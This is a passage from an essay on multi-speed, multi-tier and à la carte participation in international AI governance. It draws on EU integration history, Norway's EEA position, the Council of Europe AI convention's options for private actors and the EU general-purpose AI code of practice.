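Suppose the same four invented states sign an agreement in 2027 with a duty to report serious AI incidents. Arvia and Belmar start in 2028. Corland and Dunmore have no agency to receive the reports, so they bind themselves to start by 2032, or sooner if they pass a test. In the test, an independent secretariat sends each new agency a simulated incident and checks whether the agency can investigate it and warn the other three states within a week. A state that passes becomes a full participant without a further vote. Until then, Arvia and Belmar train its inspectors and send it their own warnings, and all four states vote on any change to the duty.

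This meets all four requirements, and the delay does relatively little harm, although for a few years the others may not learn of faults that first appear in Corland or Dunmore. EU enlargement could produce a similar real case. If Ukraine, a candidate country, joined with several extra years to build the authorities that the AI Act requires, it would follow the path of most earlier newcomers.

Now suppose that Dunmore also asks for time until 2032 before it stops its police from using live facial recognition in public. The need for time is less clear here, because a government can usually obey a ban on its own conduct by giving an order, whereas a duty to report requires people and equipment. (A ban on private companies is different, because someone has to enforce it.) Dunmore may have a transitional problem, such as an investigation that depends on the cameras, but that would justify months,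 not five years. The other members could ask for intermediate steps, such as no new cameras after 2028 and no use at demonstrations after 2029. If Dunmore refuses any step before the final date, it probably disagrees with the ban itself. Even if it keeps its word, people in Dunmore go without the protection until 2032, which is more serious than a late report.

### When the end point moves

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act suggest that the common end point can change after states have agreed on it, contrary to what the discussion above assumes. The amendments delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and added a ban on "nudification". Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban to a scandal over the chatbot Grok. The ban began to apply about five months after the Council's vote.

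For the EU's members this was ordinary lawmaking, since all of them took part. If a country outside the EU had promised in 2024 to adopt all of the Act's bans by 2030, its obligations would depend on whether the promise covered later additions. If it did, the country would have agreed to rules that nobody had written yet. If it didn't, the country would be adopting a list that the EU's members had already changed.

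Catching up also takes longer if the end point moves. Suppose a state still lacks 20 commitments and can adopt four a year. If the list never changes, it catches up in five years. If the insiders add two commitments a year, the gap shrinks by only two a year and closing it takes ten years. With three additions a year it takes 20, and with four the state never catches up. The commitments in a real regime would differ in difficulty, and a state may speed up with practice, but the calculation shows how a multi-speed regime can become lastingly divided even if every state keeps its promises.

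If insiders stopped adding rules until everyone had caught up, new AI harms would go unaddressed for years. It would be more workable to separate the essential rules from the merely desirable ones, as Wallace and Wallace suggested for the EU before its eastern enlargement. Latecomers to an AI regime would promise to meet the essential rules eventually and could vote on any change to them from the first day. Other additions would bind them only if they agreed. The essential rules are hard to word, however. An exact rule such as "no social scoring by public authorities" may miss whatever replaces social scoring, while "respect for human dignity" will cover almost any new technology but gives a reluctant government plenty of room to claim that it already complies.

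## Multi-tier participation in lasting circles

A multi-tier regime gives a permanent place to states that never promise to catch up with the core. Core states accept every commitment and decide on the rules. An outer state's obligations can still multiply, because the core keeps passing laws in the fields that the outer state has joined. The tiers continue to differ in which fields they cover and who votes on the rules.

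The picture of concentric circles can mislead because it doesn't show what is in the middle. Wallace and Wallace trace it to Christopher Tugendhat, a British member of the European Commission, who in 1984 proposed an inner circle of policies that all members already shared, such as the common market and farm policy. Members could volunteer for further projects around it. Every member would be in the middle, so this is a floor with options. In the model that Holzinger and Schimmelfennig call "core Europe", the middle is a group of countries that form a political union. The other members make up a second circle, and non-members that join some of the policies can form a third. Tugendhat accepted that states in the most circles would have the most influence, so a shared centre can still produce a core over time.

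### The argument for a core

In 1994 Schäuble, who led the Christian Democrats' group in the German parliament, and Lamers, its foreign-policy spokesman, presented the CDU/CSU paper *Überlegungen zur europäischen Politik* ("Reflections on European Policy"). The EU had 12 members and expected to have 16 soon, but its institutions had been designed for six. The two men warned that unless the EU fixed this problem within two to four years, it would become a looser group, little more than a free-trade zone.

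They start from the claim that deep cooperation needs members who want it. Interests within the EU were diverging as economies at different levels of development joined, and countries from the North Cape to Gibraltar disagreed about which problems to tackle first. A common currency or defence policy would work only among states ready to integrate that deeply.

The five or six countries in the proposed core, with Germany and France at its centre, were not especially like-minded. One of the core's tasks was to stop the EU from splitting into a south-western group, loosely led by France and prone to protectionism, and a north-eastern group, loosely led by Germany and committed to free trade. The French and German governments also disagreed about industrial policy and defence, but they were willing to settle such disagreements together. A core of an AI regime could likewise include states that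 disagree about facial recognition, provided they accept a common way of deciding.

The next premise is that unanimity gives the least willing government a veto. That was true of changes to the EU treaties, for which Schäuble and Lamers wanted to replace unanimity with a quorum still to be worked out. It was less true of ordinary laws, many of which governments could already pass by majority vote. It is even less true of most AI diplomacy, since willing states can sign a treaty without asking the others. They need the others' consent mainly when they want to use shared institutions. Schäuble and Lamers wanted to use the EU's institutions because they feared that cooperation outside the treaties would encourage a Europe à la carte.

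Schäuble and Lamers concluded that states must not use their vetoes to block others that are willing and able to go further. This follows only if the states left behind will not be worse off. Schäuble and Lamers dealt with this by insisting that the core stay open to every member willing and able to meet its demands. They wrote that the core should convince Italy, Spain and Britain that it was ready to include them. They saw the core as a way to reconcile deeper integration with a larger membership.

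The proposal is multi-tier by the test used here, although the paper also uses the phrase "several speeds", which implies that outsiders would join later. The paper set no date for them to join and did not require them to.

### The gulf and the open door

Wallace and Wallace, writing a few months later, warned of an "unbridgeable gulf" between a small supposed core and the other countries. Here too, they worried most about a split between richer and poorer members, because the richer ones had a financial reason to keep the core small. Germany had covered most of the extra claims of new members since the Community began, and many poorer countries to the east were now applying to join. Within a smaller core, Germany, France and the Netherlands could maintain existing transfers at modest cost.

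The reply is that an open core creates no gulf, and the history of the euro partly supports this. Italy, which Schäuble and Lamers had left outside their core, was admitted, and the euro area grew from 11 countries in 1999 to 21 in 2026. Several of the newer members are much poorer than the founders, while the longest-standing outsiders have included Denmark, Sweden and, until it left the EU, Britain, all of them rich. Membership has therefore not stayed divided between rich and poor countries, as Wallace and Wallace most feared.

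They also feared that the core would pull away from less enthusiastic members. This fear was better founded, because keeping the core open helps only states that want to join. Wallace and Wallace suggested that the less enthusiastic members should commit in advance to some of the deeper obligations, at least as medium-term goals. That would turn part of the outer circle into a multi-speed group and leave only the states determined to refuse in a lasting tier.

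### Denmark and Britain, outsiders with a vote

Denmark was strong enough to join the core but chose to stay out of parts of it. In 1994 CDU/CSU counted it, with Ireland and the five core countries, among those closest to meeting the Maastricht criteria for the single currency. Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992. At a summit in Edinburgh that December, the other governments accepted Danish exemptions on the currency, defence, and police and justice policy, and a second referendum then approved the treaty.

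In theory, the euro should have attracted Denmark, because the countries that use it can keep many of its benefits to themselves. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig argue that the countries with opt-outs stayed out partly because their governments lost referendums or expected to lose them. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000.

Denmark mainly gains control over sensitive subjects while staying in the single market. Wallace and Wallace point out that the Edinburgh summit also gave it more room to keep distinct and higher standards in environmental and social policy, so exemptions don't always mean lower standards. A state in the outer circle of an AI regime might similarly protect people better than the core does.

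Denmark has less influence in the fields it has opted out of. Its central bank keeps the krone within a narrow band around the euro, so it largely follows interest rates set by the European Central Bank's Governing Council, on which it has no seat. Denmark belongs to the Schengen area but does not vote on new Schengen laws adopted under the EU's justice policy, and it has six months to decide whether to apply each one. In 2015 Danish voters refused to replace the justice exemption with a right to opt in to such laws one at a time, and in 2017 Denmark lost its full membership of Europol and had to accept a cooperation agreement instead.

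Denmark takes part in all other decisions as a full member. It votes in the Council, elects members of the European Parliament and nominates a commissioner, so it helps write most of the laws it must follow.

Britain was in a similar position but had more choice. It kept its currency and border checks, and it could opt into police and asylum laws one by one. In 2014 it withdrew from about 130 older police and criminal-justice measures and immediately rejoined 35 of them. Britain was therefore in an outer tier but participated à la carte in that field. Like Denmark, it paid into the EU budget and voted on the rules of the single market, including those for its large financial sector.

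Britain's vote became less reassuring once the euro countries began to meet and integrate on their own. Leruth and Lord report that when the British prime minister David Cameron proposed a referendum on membership, he pointed to the difficulties that closer euro integration could cause for Britain. The EU partly addressed the problem from 2013 by requiring many decisions of its banking regulator to win separate majorities among the countries inside and outside the new banking union, so the core could not simply outvote the rest. An AI regime could use the same rule wherever a core's decisions affect the outer circle.

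Leruth and Lord also suggest how such a tier can last without anybody planning it. Once a country decides to take part or stay out, its banks, laws and officials' careers adapt to that decision and make it harder to reverse, even if the country was only being cautious at first. Britain and the euro countries may have been moving apart in this way since the 1990s, or even the 1970s.

### Norway, an outsider without a vote

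Schäuble and Lamers expected Norway to be one of the 16 members, but its voters rejected membership in November 1994, as they had in 1972. Norway takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), as do Iceland and Liechtenstein.

Norway gains a great deal of trade from the EEA Agreement. According to the Norwegian Government's *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* (2026), its annual programme for EU affairs, over 400,000 Norwegian jobs depend on the Agreement, and two thirds of the country's exports go to the EU. Some of those jobs would exist without the Agreement, so the jobs figure probably overstates the Agreement's value.

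In return, Norway finances grants to poorer EU members, pays towards the EU programmes it joins and, above all, takes over EU law for the internal market. An act enters the Agreement only when the EU and the three EEA states agree to it in a Joint Committee. Norway can comment before the EU decides, as the three states recently did on a proposed law about deliveries, according to the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*. But it has no vote on the law. Critics call this "fax democracy", because Norway is said to wait for its laws to arrive from Brussels by fax. Leruth and Lord think that taking part without full membership logically means taking part without full decision rights. Wallace and Wallace called this situation of outer circles "structural dependency".

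Norway may refuse an EU act, but doing so can suspend the related part of the EEA Agreement. In 2011 its government announced that it would refuse a 2008 EU postal directive, but a new government dropped the refusal two years later. Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard* reports that the directive was not properly in Norwegian law until 2016, six years after the deadline.

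Delay is thus the easier way to resist, though much of it has more ordinary causes. Euractiv reports that the backlog of EU acts awaiting incorporation rose from 506 in 2014 to a record 671 in 2026. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) gives a lower figure, 595 on 8 April. Officials of EFTA, the trade group to which the three states and Switzerland belong, blame the volume and complexity of EU law. They recorded 807 new acts in 2025, compared with 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. The Joint Committee added 388 acts to the Agreement in the six months to 18 May 2026. At that pace it would add about 790 a year, slightly fewer than the EU produced in 2025, so the backlog would barely change.

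The European Commission has lost patience with these delays. Nicolas von Lingen, who heads its EEA unit, said in September 2026 that the Agreement does not provide for any inherent delay and that the three states must follow the same rules as the members. Delay also gives them little influence over the rules. They can postpone a rule for years, but they still end up adopting what the EU wrote.

Voters in these countries seem to find the bargain tolerable. In August 2026 Icelanders rejected further talks on joining the EU, and their prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, concluded that most of the country was satisfied with the present arrangement. But a referendum on membership shows only whether people would accept membership to get a vote on EU laws, not whether they would like to have that vote.

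### The rings around the EU AI Act

The AI Act has rings of its own, and the Danish and Norwegian positions account for two of the differences between them.

| Ring | What ties it to the Act | Vote on the Act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | EU law | Yes | Bound, with Denmark exempt from several limits on policing |
| Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | EEA Agreement, once it includes the Act | No | Not yet bound |
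| Candidate countries | Duty to adopt EU law in order to join | No | Preparing, but not yet bound |
| Companies elsewhere | The Act's conditions for selling or using AI systems in the EU | No | Bound for their EU business |

**The EEA ring is formal but unfinished.** The Commission did not mark its proposal as relevant to the EEA, but the Council did in December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group agreed the following year. According to a December 2024 ministry note reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, the Norwegian parliament must consent. The text of the Act must then go into the EEA Agreement unchanged, except for adaptations the Joint Committee approves.

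One adaptation concerns who supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act gives the Commission, through its AI Office, the sole power to enforce the rules on these models. Norway is not an EU member, so the parties must settle who will have that power over a Norwegian developer. For now this is mostly a matter of principle, because Norway has few or no companies that supply such models, according to Europalov.

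The other, larger gap is in police and criminal-justice cooperation, which falls outside the EEA Agreement. The ministry's starting point was therefore that the Act's provisions on law enforcement would also fall outside it, although some might apply through Schengen. Norway could thus end up in a position close to Denmark's on police use of AI. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, to which the Act refers, is not part of the Agreement either, but the ministry notes that it largely matches the European Convention on Human Rights, which does bind Norway.

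Norway had hoped to have its own AI law in force from late summer 2026. By August the government was aiming to present a bill in spring 2027, depending on talks with the EU, according to *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026). On 30 October it opened a consultation on the EU's latest amendments to its AI Act, according to *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026). Since 2 August, a company that runs a chatbot in Copenhagen has had to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, but the Act does not require it to do so in Oslo. Norway's data-protection, criminal and copyright laws still apply to AI.

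Norway intends to adopt most of the Act, so on this law it looks more like a late joiner than a permanent outsider. It will still have no vote on the next amendments.

**Candidate countries are meant to leave their ring by joining the EU.** Ukraine, for example, will be bound by the AI Act and get a vote if it joins, so it is on a multi-speed path, although no date is guaranteed. Türkiye has legally been a candidate since 1999, but its prospects of joining are weaker than that status suggests.

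**The outermost ring comes from market power.** The Act covers a company anywhere in the world that places an AI system on the EU market, and in some cases one whose system produces results for use there. Norwegian companies that sell to EU customers must therefore already comply, even though the Act does not yet apply to Norway through the EEA Agreement. American developers that sell to EU customers must comply too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

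A foreign company that does business in the EU has a legal duty to follow the EU AI Act, but it can escape that duty by leaving the market. The duty works because the market is too valuable to abandon. Some companies may also apply the EU's rules to customers elsewhere if one version of a product is cheaper than two, but the Act doesn't require this. Their home governments have made no commitment and remain outsiders. A user in Brazil may benefit from the rules, but has no right to their protection and could lose it if the company's costs change.

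Market power is also of little use against a foreign state. The EU can require an American company to test a hiring system before selling it in France, but it has no commercial leverage to stop a police force on another continent from using live facial recognition on its own streets. The EEA Agreement leaves out most police matters, and Denmark is exempt from several of the limits even though it is an EU member. So the rules for products spread outwards through the rings fairly well, while the limits on what governments may do to people mostly stop at or before the EU's border. This is a serious weakness for a regime about values, and counting how many companies comply could easily miss it.

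### A promise that some states cannot use

A core may promise to admit everyone and still set conditions that some states can never meet. Suppose that Arvia and Belmar form the core of an AI regime and will admit any state that runs its own laboratory for testing the most advanced AI models. Their agreement describes two other states, Corland and Dunmore, as future members of the core. Corland has the money and the engineers, and makes a binding commitment to open a laboratory by 2032. Dunmore has 80,000 inhabitants, and a laboratory would cost more than its government spends in a year.

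The arrangement is multi-speed for Corland but multi-tier for Dunmore, whose row in the table will never be filled, despite any promise in the agreement. The regime is multi-tier as long as Dunmore stays outside, and calling Dunmore a "future member" mainly hides this from its voters.

Some entry conditions exclude states no matter how much they reform. Morocco applied to join the European Communities in 1987 and was turned away because only European states may join. Similarly, if a core admits only states that score above the median on AI safety, at least half of all states will fail however much they all improve.

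A state can also fail an entry condition on purpose. Sweden has no opt-out from the euro and is legally obliged to adopt it eventually, but one condition is membership of an exchange-rate mechanism that Sweden has chosen not to join. Sweden and Dunmore both stay outside indefinitely, though Sweden could change this by its own decision. The formula "willing and able" does not distinguish between the two cases, so a core that uses it should at least say which of the two conditions an excluded state has failed.

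A fair way to check the condition is to ask whether a willing state could meet it with ordinary help. Dunmore might share Corland's laboratory, or act on the results of tests that Arvia runs for it. Either arrangement would serve the condition's purpose, which is to have someone competent test the models before people in Dunmore use them. If Arvia and Belmar refuse both and can't explain what a separate laboratory would add, the condition is probably there to keep the core small.

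## À la carte participation

À la carte participation has neither a common destination nor a core. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf (1979) made the best-known argument for it in *A Third Europe*, a lecture in Florence.

### Dahrendorf's lecture

While he was a European commissioner in the early 1970s, Dahrendorf criticised the institutions of the European Communities in the newspaper *Die Zeit* under the name Wieland Europa, as Poggiolini (2019) recounts in *Le tre Europe di Ralf Dahrendorf*.

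Dahrendorf's lecture divides European integration into periods. Until 1970 the Communities had limited aims, mainly a customs union, and institutions suited to them. In the 1970s governments found new ways to cooperate outside those institutions, which became less relevant but more of a burden on the members. Dahrendorf feared that governments would start to defy court rulings and withhold money, and that the Community might break up within a year. It did not break up, so the case for the "third Europe" of the title cannot rely on that emergency.

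Under the proposal, members would take a short list of truly political decisions together. On everything else, states with a common interest would adopt a common policy and the others could stay out, as normal practice rather than an exception. Dahrendorf's example was the European Monetary System, which had begun that March to limit swings between currencies. Joining was open to every member but optional (Brunazzo 2019, *The Evolution of EU Differentiated Integration between Crises and Dilemmas*). Dahrendorf thought its success was already attracting states that had not joined, and that à la carte projects would usually become common policies.

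This hope puts Dahrendorf closer to the multi-speed model than most later users of the phrase, although nobody in his scheme would promise to reach a common goal eventually. The example partly supports this hope. Spain, Britain and Portugal joined the system's exchange-rate mechanism between 1989 and 1992, and most of its members later adopted the euro. But currency traders drove Britain out of the mechanism in September 1992, and it never rejoined.

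Dahrendorf was arguing against the common belief in Brussels that a European interest is either general or does not exist. In the lecture, he mocked this as the creed that "Europe has to hurt in order to be good". The British think tank Open Europe (2013) reprinted the passage when Britain was again debating its place in the EU. Dahrendorf also thought that uniform rules had failed to produce uniform behaviour, because some members cheated and others demanded exceptions until complicated systems stopped working.

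The phrase "à la carte" was already a reproach when Dahrendorf took it up in 1979. Tindemans had used it nearly four years earlier to describe what his own plan was not. People who proposed different speeds had to reassure critics that they were not proposing free choice, and "à la carte" was a convenient name for what they rejected. Also in 1979, three senior figures whom the governments had asked for advice on the institutions rejected any permanent and systematic differentiation. They were mainly worried about a two-tier system, but their position would also have ruled out a permanent à la carte system. Brunazzo describes a 1985 report by a committee under the Irish senator James Dooge that accepted differences only if they were temporary and had purely economic and social grounds, so a state could not be exempted simply because it disagreed.

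According to the reference entry *À la carte Europe*, later opponents expected the model to cause disorder, weaken solidarity and make the union unmanageable. The entry also states that some governments take up the idea to show their opposition to particular priorities. The EU never adopted the model, and its record of exemptions does not show a pattern of members freely choosing which policies to join.

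### Three kinds of menu

People use the phrase for at least three arrangements, and an objection to one of them may not apply to the others.

A free menu has no compulsory items. Suppose Dunmore, one of the four invented states, accepts only the duty to report serious AI incidents. It then has the same standing as Arvia, which accepts everything, and neither can complain that the other has fallen short.

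Dahrendorf's own proposal would have made the short list binding on everyone and left the rest optional. Members could disagree about what belongs on the list, and the list could grow. In Telos' *Re-inventing Europe after the Irish No*, Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, suggested using entry conditions as the minimum requirements instead. EU members would have to be democracies that respect human rights and take part in the single market. Beyond that, they would increasingly pick the policies they wanted.

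Schmidt developed this into a "soft core" in Social Europe's *Europe's 'soft-core' future of differentiated integration*. Different groups of states would take part in different policies, but a single set of EU institutions would run them all. Every member could speak on every policy but vote only on those it had joined. Norway and Switzerland, which belong to the Schengen area but not to the EU, would get a voice and a vote on Schengen. No state could opt out of the rule of law, free elections, independent courts or a free press.

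Schmidt prefers this to a hard core because countries that lead on one subject may be unable or unwilling to lead on another. France and Germany, the countries usually proposed for such a core, still disagreed about how to run the euro.

Schmidt denies that her "soft core" of overlapping groups of states is à la carte, a term she reserves for arrangements in which every state chooses differently. She calls her version "menu Europe", with the single market as the shared main course. But it has no fixed group of leading states, so it is still à la carte above a shared minimum, with common institutions added. Through those institutions, a state that stays out of a project can still tell the participants how their plans would affect it. Today's AI agreements have overlapping groups but no common institutions. A state outside the G7, for example, has no right to be heard when the G7 revises its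 Hiroshima code.

### The case for letting states choose

The main attraction of à la carte participation is that each state consents to every commitment it takes on. A parliament that votes on each commitment separately knows what it has accepted and has less excuse for neglecting it later. A government that accepted a ban on police facial recognition only to get the rest of a package might enforce the ban half-heartedly. Leruth and Lord raise the possibility that differentiation may be valuable because it gives each national democracy more freedom of choice.

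Willing states can also start without waiting for the others, and this advantage grows with the number of commitments. Suppose 100 states consider ten commitments, and each state has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one of them acceptable, independently of the rest. If they must take all ten or none, only about 11 states will join (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). If they can choose, each commitment will have about 80 participants. The example exaggerates the gap, because a government that likes one rule on AI probably likes others, and because a package makes it easier for governments to accept rules they dislike in exchange for rules they want. Even so, a menu would probably attract many more states to most of the commitments on a long list.

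Unlike an outer tier, a menu also leaves room for real differences in values without marking anyone as a lesser member. A government that prefers to have officials review AI systems in advance could decline a right to explanation and still accept a duty to report incidents. It would not have to present its disagreement as a delay in adopting the right.

### When a choice affects others

Critics object that states will take the benefits and avoid the burdens. Dunmore might read other states' incident warnings but never send its own, which is a form of free riding. Leruth and Lord ask whether differentiation devalues what they call "fair schemes of co-operation", in which everyone who gains also contributes.

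Defenders of à la carte participation reply that choice harms no one when the commitments are independent of each other. The states that accept a commitment must get its full benefit whatever the others do, and a state that declines it must leave them no worse off. Christopher Lord similarly proposes judging differentiation by how well it manages externalities, the effects of one state's choice on others. He is most concerned with externalities that affect what governments owe their own publics, such as democracy, justice and freedom from arbitrary domination.

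Some AI commitments depend little on whether other countries adopt them. If Corland declines a right to explanation, people in Arvia who apply to local banks still get explanations. A ban on social scoring by governments is similar, as long as each government would score only its own residents.

A duty to report incidents does not stand alone, because much of a report's value is to other countries. A duty to test advanced models before release does not stand alone either. A developer in Dunmore could put an untested model online, and somebody could use it the same day to attack a hospital's computers in Arvia, where local testing rules would not help the hospital. The defenders' reply becomes weaker the more a commitment concerns what an AI system can do across borders.

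Commitments can also depend on one another within a single country. A bank can explain what role an AI system played in refusing a loan only if the developer has documented how the system works. A state that accepts the right to explanation but declines the duty to keep such documents promises its citizens explanations that its banks may be unable to give. States should therefore have to accept or decline the two commitments together.

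The reply also covers only harm to other states. If Dunmore declines the ban on social scoring, people in Arvia may lose nothing, but people in Dunmore go without its protection. In an agreement on the width of railway tracks, a choice that affected only Dunmore would be Dunmore's own business. But human rights agreements exist partly because governments sometimes mistreat their own people, which is a good reason to make some commitments mandatory even when opting out would harm no other state.

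### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the main example in international AI law of a treaty that combines minimum obligations with some choice for its parties. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Argentina, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this negotiating setting affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

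Article 3(1)(a) of the convention requires every party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) covers other private actors, such as banks and software companies. Each party must address the risks that these actors' AI activities create, in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose, but it can choose how. It can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

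The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations:

| Party | Declared | Choice for private actors |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | Apply the convention's principles and obligations |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | Take "other appropriate measures" |
| EU | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | Apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act |

The EU's declaration accepts the same obligations as Norway's, so it is not a third option. It also names the AI Act as the law that will carry them out, which ties the EU's promise partly to the Act's timetable, although the declaration says other EU laws may contribute too. The Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, will not apply until December 2027.

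Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's wording and lists no measures. It shows which option Ukraine chose, but a Ukrainian who is refused a loan cannot learn from it what the bank must do. Parties can amend their declarations, so Ukraine could switch to the fuller option later, for instance if it joins the EU and the AI Act begins to apply there.

The two options may differ less than they seem to, because the convention gives every party a lot of discretion. Its articles repeatedly require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can be enough, according to the Council of Europe. Administrative and non-binding measures may also count. The drafters intended to make existing human rights obligations work for AI, not to create new rights. Norway has mainly given up the freedom to treat private companies separately. Other parties can ask it how it applies each principle, such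 as transparency or accountability, to these companies, whereas they can ask Ukraine only whether its measures as a whole serve the convention's purpose.

Critics attacked the choice from the start. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, the analyst Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group says the treaty's opt-in nature makes it not especially binding. This goes too far, since every party must still address private companies in some way.

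Reiners is more persuasive about national security. Parties need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law, and national defence is outside it entirely. These exemptions limit the convention's minimum obligations and are open to every party, whatever it declares about companies. The convention does cover ordinary policing, whereas Denmark does not accept several of the AI Act's limits in that area. But the explanatory report allows governments to take account of the "specificities" of law enforcement and border control, a term that a reluctant interior ministry could interpret broadly.

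The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, as Eunews reports. On 23 October 2026 the EU was the only one of the 21 signatories that had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified on 5 December 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

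Many states have signed the treaty, but none has ratified it yet. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. So have five of the 11 other states that took part in the talks: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Giving states a choice over private companies may have made signing easier, but nobody knows how many would have signed a stricter text.

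### A menu for companies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers companies a similar choice. Thirteen independent experts drew it up to help developers comply with the AI Act, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

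The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and lists Elon Musk's xAI separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that other parts of the AI Act and the code would harm innovation. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025) and was still not on the list in September 2026. Some of the 21 may have left out the safety chapter, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as optional for companies that neither develop nor plan to develop the most advanced models.

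A company that declines a chapter of the code still has the legal duty behind it. xAI must still comply with the Act on transparency and copyright, but it must show this by other adequate means. Meta must use other means to show compliance with all its duties. The Act sets the minimum requirements, and following the code is one way for a company to show that it meets them.

This arrangement deals fairly well with the complaint about benefits and burdens. Only companies that sign get a simpler way to prove compliance and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. xAI cannot use the copyright chapter as evidence of good behaviour without accepting its requirements.

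But as the reward for signing grows, the choice becomes less free. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal showed that this was an exaggeration, but a regulator could make a voluntary code compulsory by burdening non-signatories heavily enough. The case is also an imperfect guide to states, which cannot move away from their neighbours the way a company that dislikes the floor can leave the EU market.

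### Who checks a substitute

The convention and the code both let participants choose how to reach a result that the floor requires, but not whether to reach it. A substitute may be as good as the standard method, or it may be an excuse for doing very little, so someone must be able to judge substitutes and reject inadequate ones.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can assess a company's alternative to the code of practice and fine the company if that alternative falls short. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a follow-up mechanism for its parties, but each government chooses its own "appropriate measures" and describes them in a declaration to the Secretary General, which the other parties don't have to approve. The convention's minimum standard is therefore weaker, even though it covers human rights and the code covers matters such as technical documentation.

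The Council of Europe cannot copy the Commission's powers, since it has no market from which to exclude a state. But it could ask each party that chose "other appropriate measures" to name in its declaration the laws it relies on and the authority that enforces them. Other governments and the public could then at least compare those laws with the convention's principles. Ukraine, for example, could probably list its data-protection and consumer laws quickly, and any gaps would then be visible.

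The right to amend a declaration also makes the mandatory obligations more important than the optional ones. A government can replace the full obligations for companies with weaker measures by sending a new declaration, but to stop applying the convention to its own ministries, it would have to leave the treaty or describe their work as national security.

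## Effects on cohesion

Governments may accept a commitment years after declining it, or leave even after accepting every commitment. Cohesion can therefore be measured by the share of initial outsiders that eventually join, or by whether members stay and do what they agreed to do. The two measures can move in opposite directions, since a regime could gain ten members in a year while half of its existing members stop enforcing its rules.

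A count of exemptions does not measure cohesion. Britain held a seventh of the EU's active treaty exemptions before it left in 2020, according to Schimmelfennig and Tekin. Its departure made the EU's legal record look more uniform, although the EU had just lost one of its largest members.

### Why some groups attract outsiders

Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union*, proposed a theory of whether union members that refuse to join a project at first will join it later, and expanded it into a book in 2006. In this theory, the outcome depends mainly on the kind of good the project produces. The most important property is excludability, meaning whether insiders can keep the benefit from outsiders. Rivalry also matters, meaning whether one state's use of the good leaves less for the rest. Network goods, such as telephone systems, even become more valuable with each new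 user.

The table shows the gain or loss to the next state that joins a commitment, in three versions of a model with ten identical states. Each state gives up 3 units of benefit to join. In the first version, every insider adds 1 unit to the benefit of all ten states. In the second, every insider adds 1 unit to the benefit of insiders only. The third is like the first, except that every insider also adds an extra 0.5 units to the benefit of each outsider, for instance because savers move their money to countries that have not signed a tax agreement.

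| Insiders so far | Everyone benefits | Only insiders benefit | Everyone benefits, outsiders get extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 | −3.5 |
| 6 | −2 | +4 | −5 |
| 9 | −2 | +7 | −6.5 |

When members and non-members benefit alike, a new member gives up 3 and gains only the 1 that it adds itself, so joining leaves it 2 worse off however many others have joined. If all ten join, each gets 10 − 3 = 7, which is better than having no agreement. But any one of them could then leave and get 9, because it would still benefit from what the other nine provide while contributing nothing. This free riding weakens cohesion in both senses, because outsiders have no reason to join and members have a reason to leave.

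When only insiders benefit, a regime is hard to start. One state alone would lose 2, two states would lose 1 each, and three would break even. A fourth member gains 4 − 3 = 1, and each later member gains more than the one before. A state that leaves a full group of ten gives up 7 and gets nothing in return.

In the third version, each new member makes staying outside more attractive. This version resembles a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, where use depletes the stock and nobody can be kept out. Kölliker distinguishes six kinds of good and expects outsiders to be least drawn to join arrangements that provide common-pool resources and most drawn to join those that provide excludable network goods.

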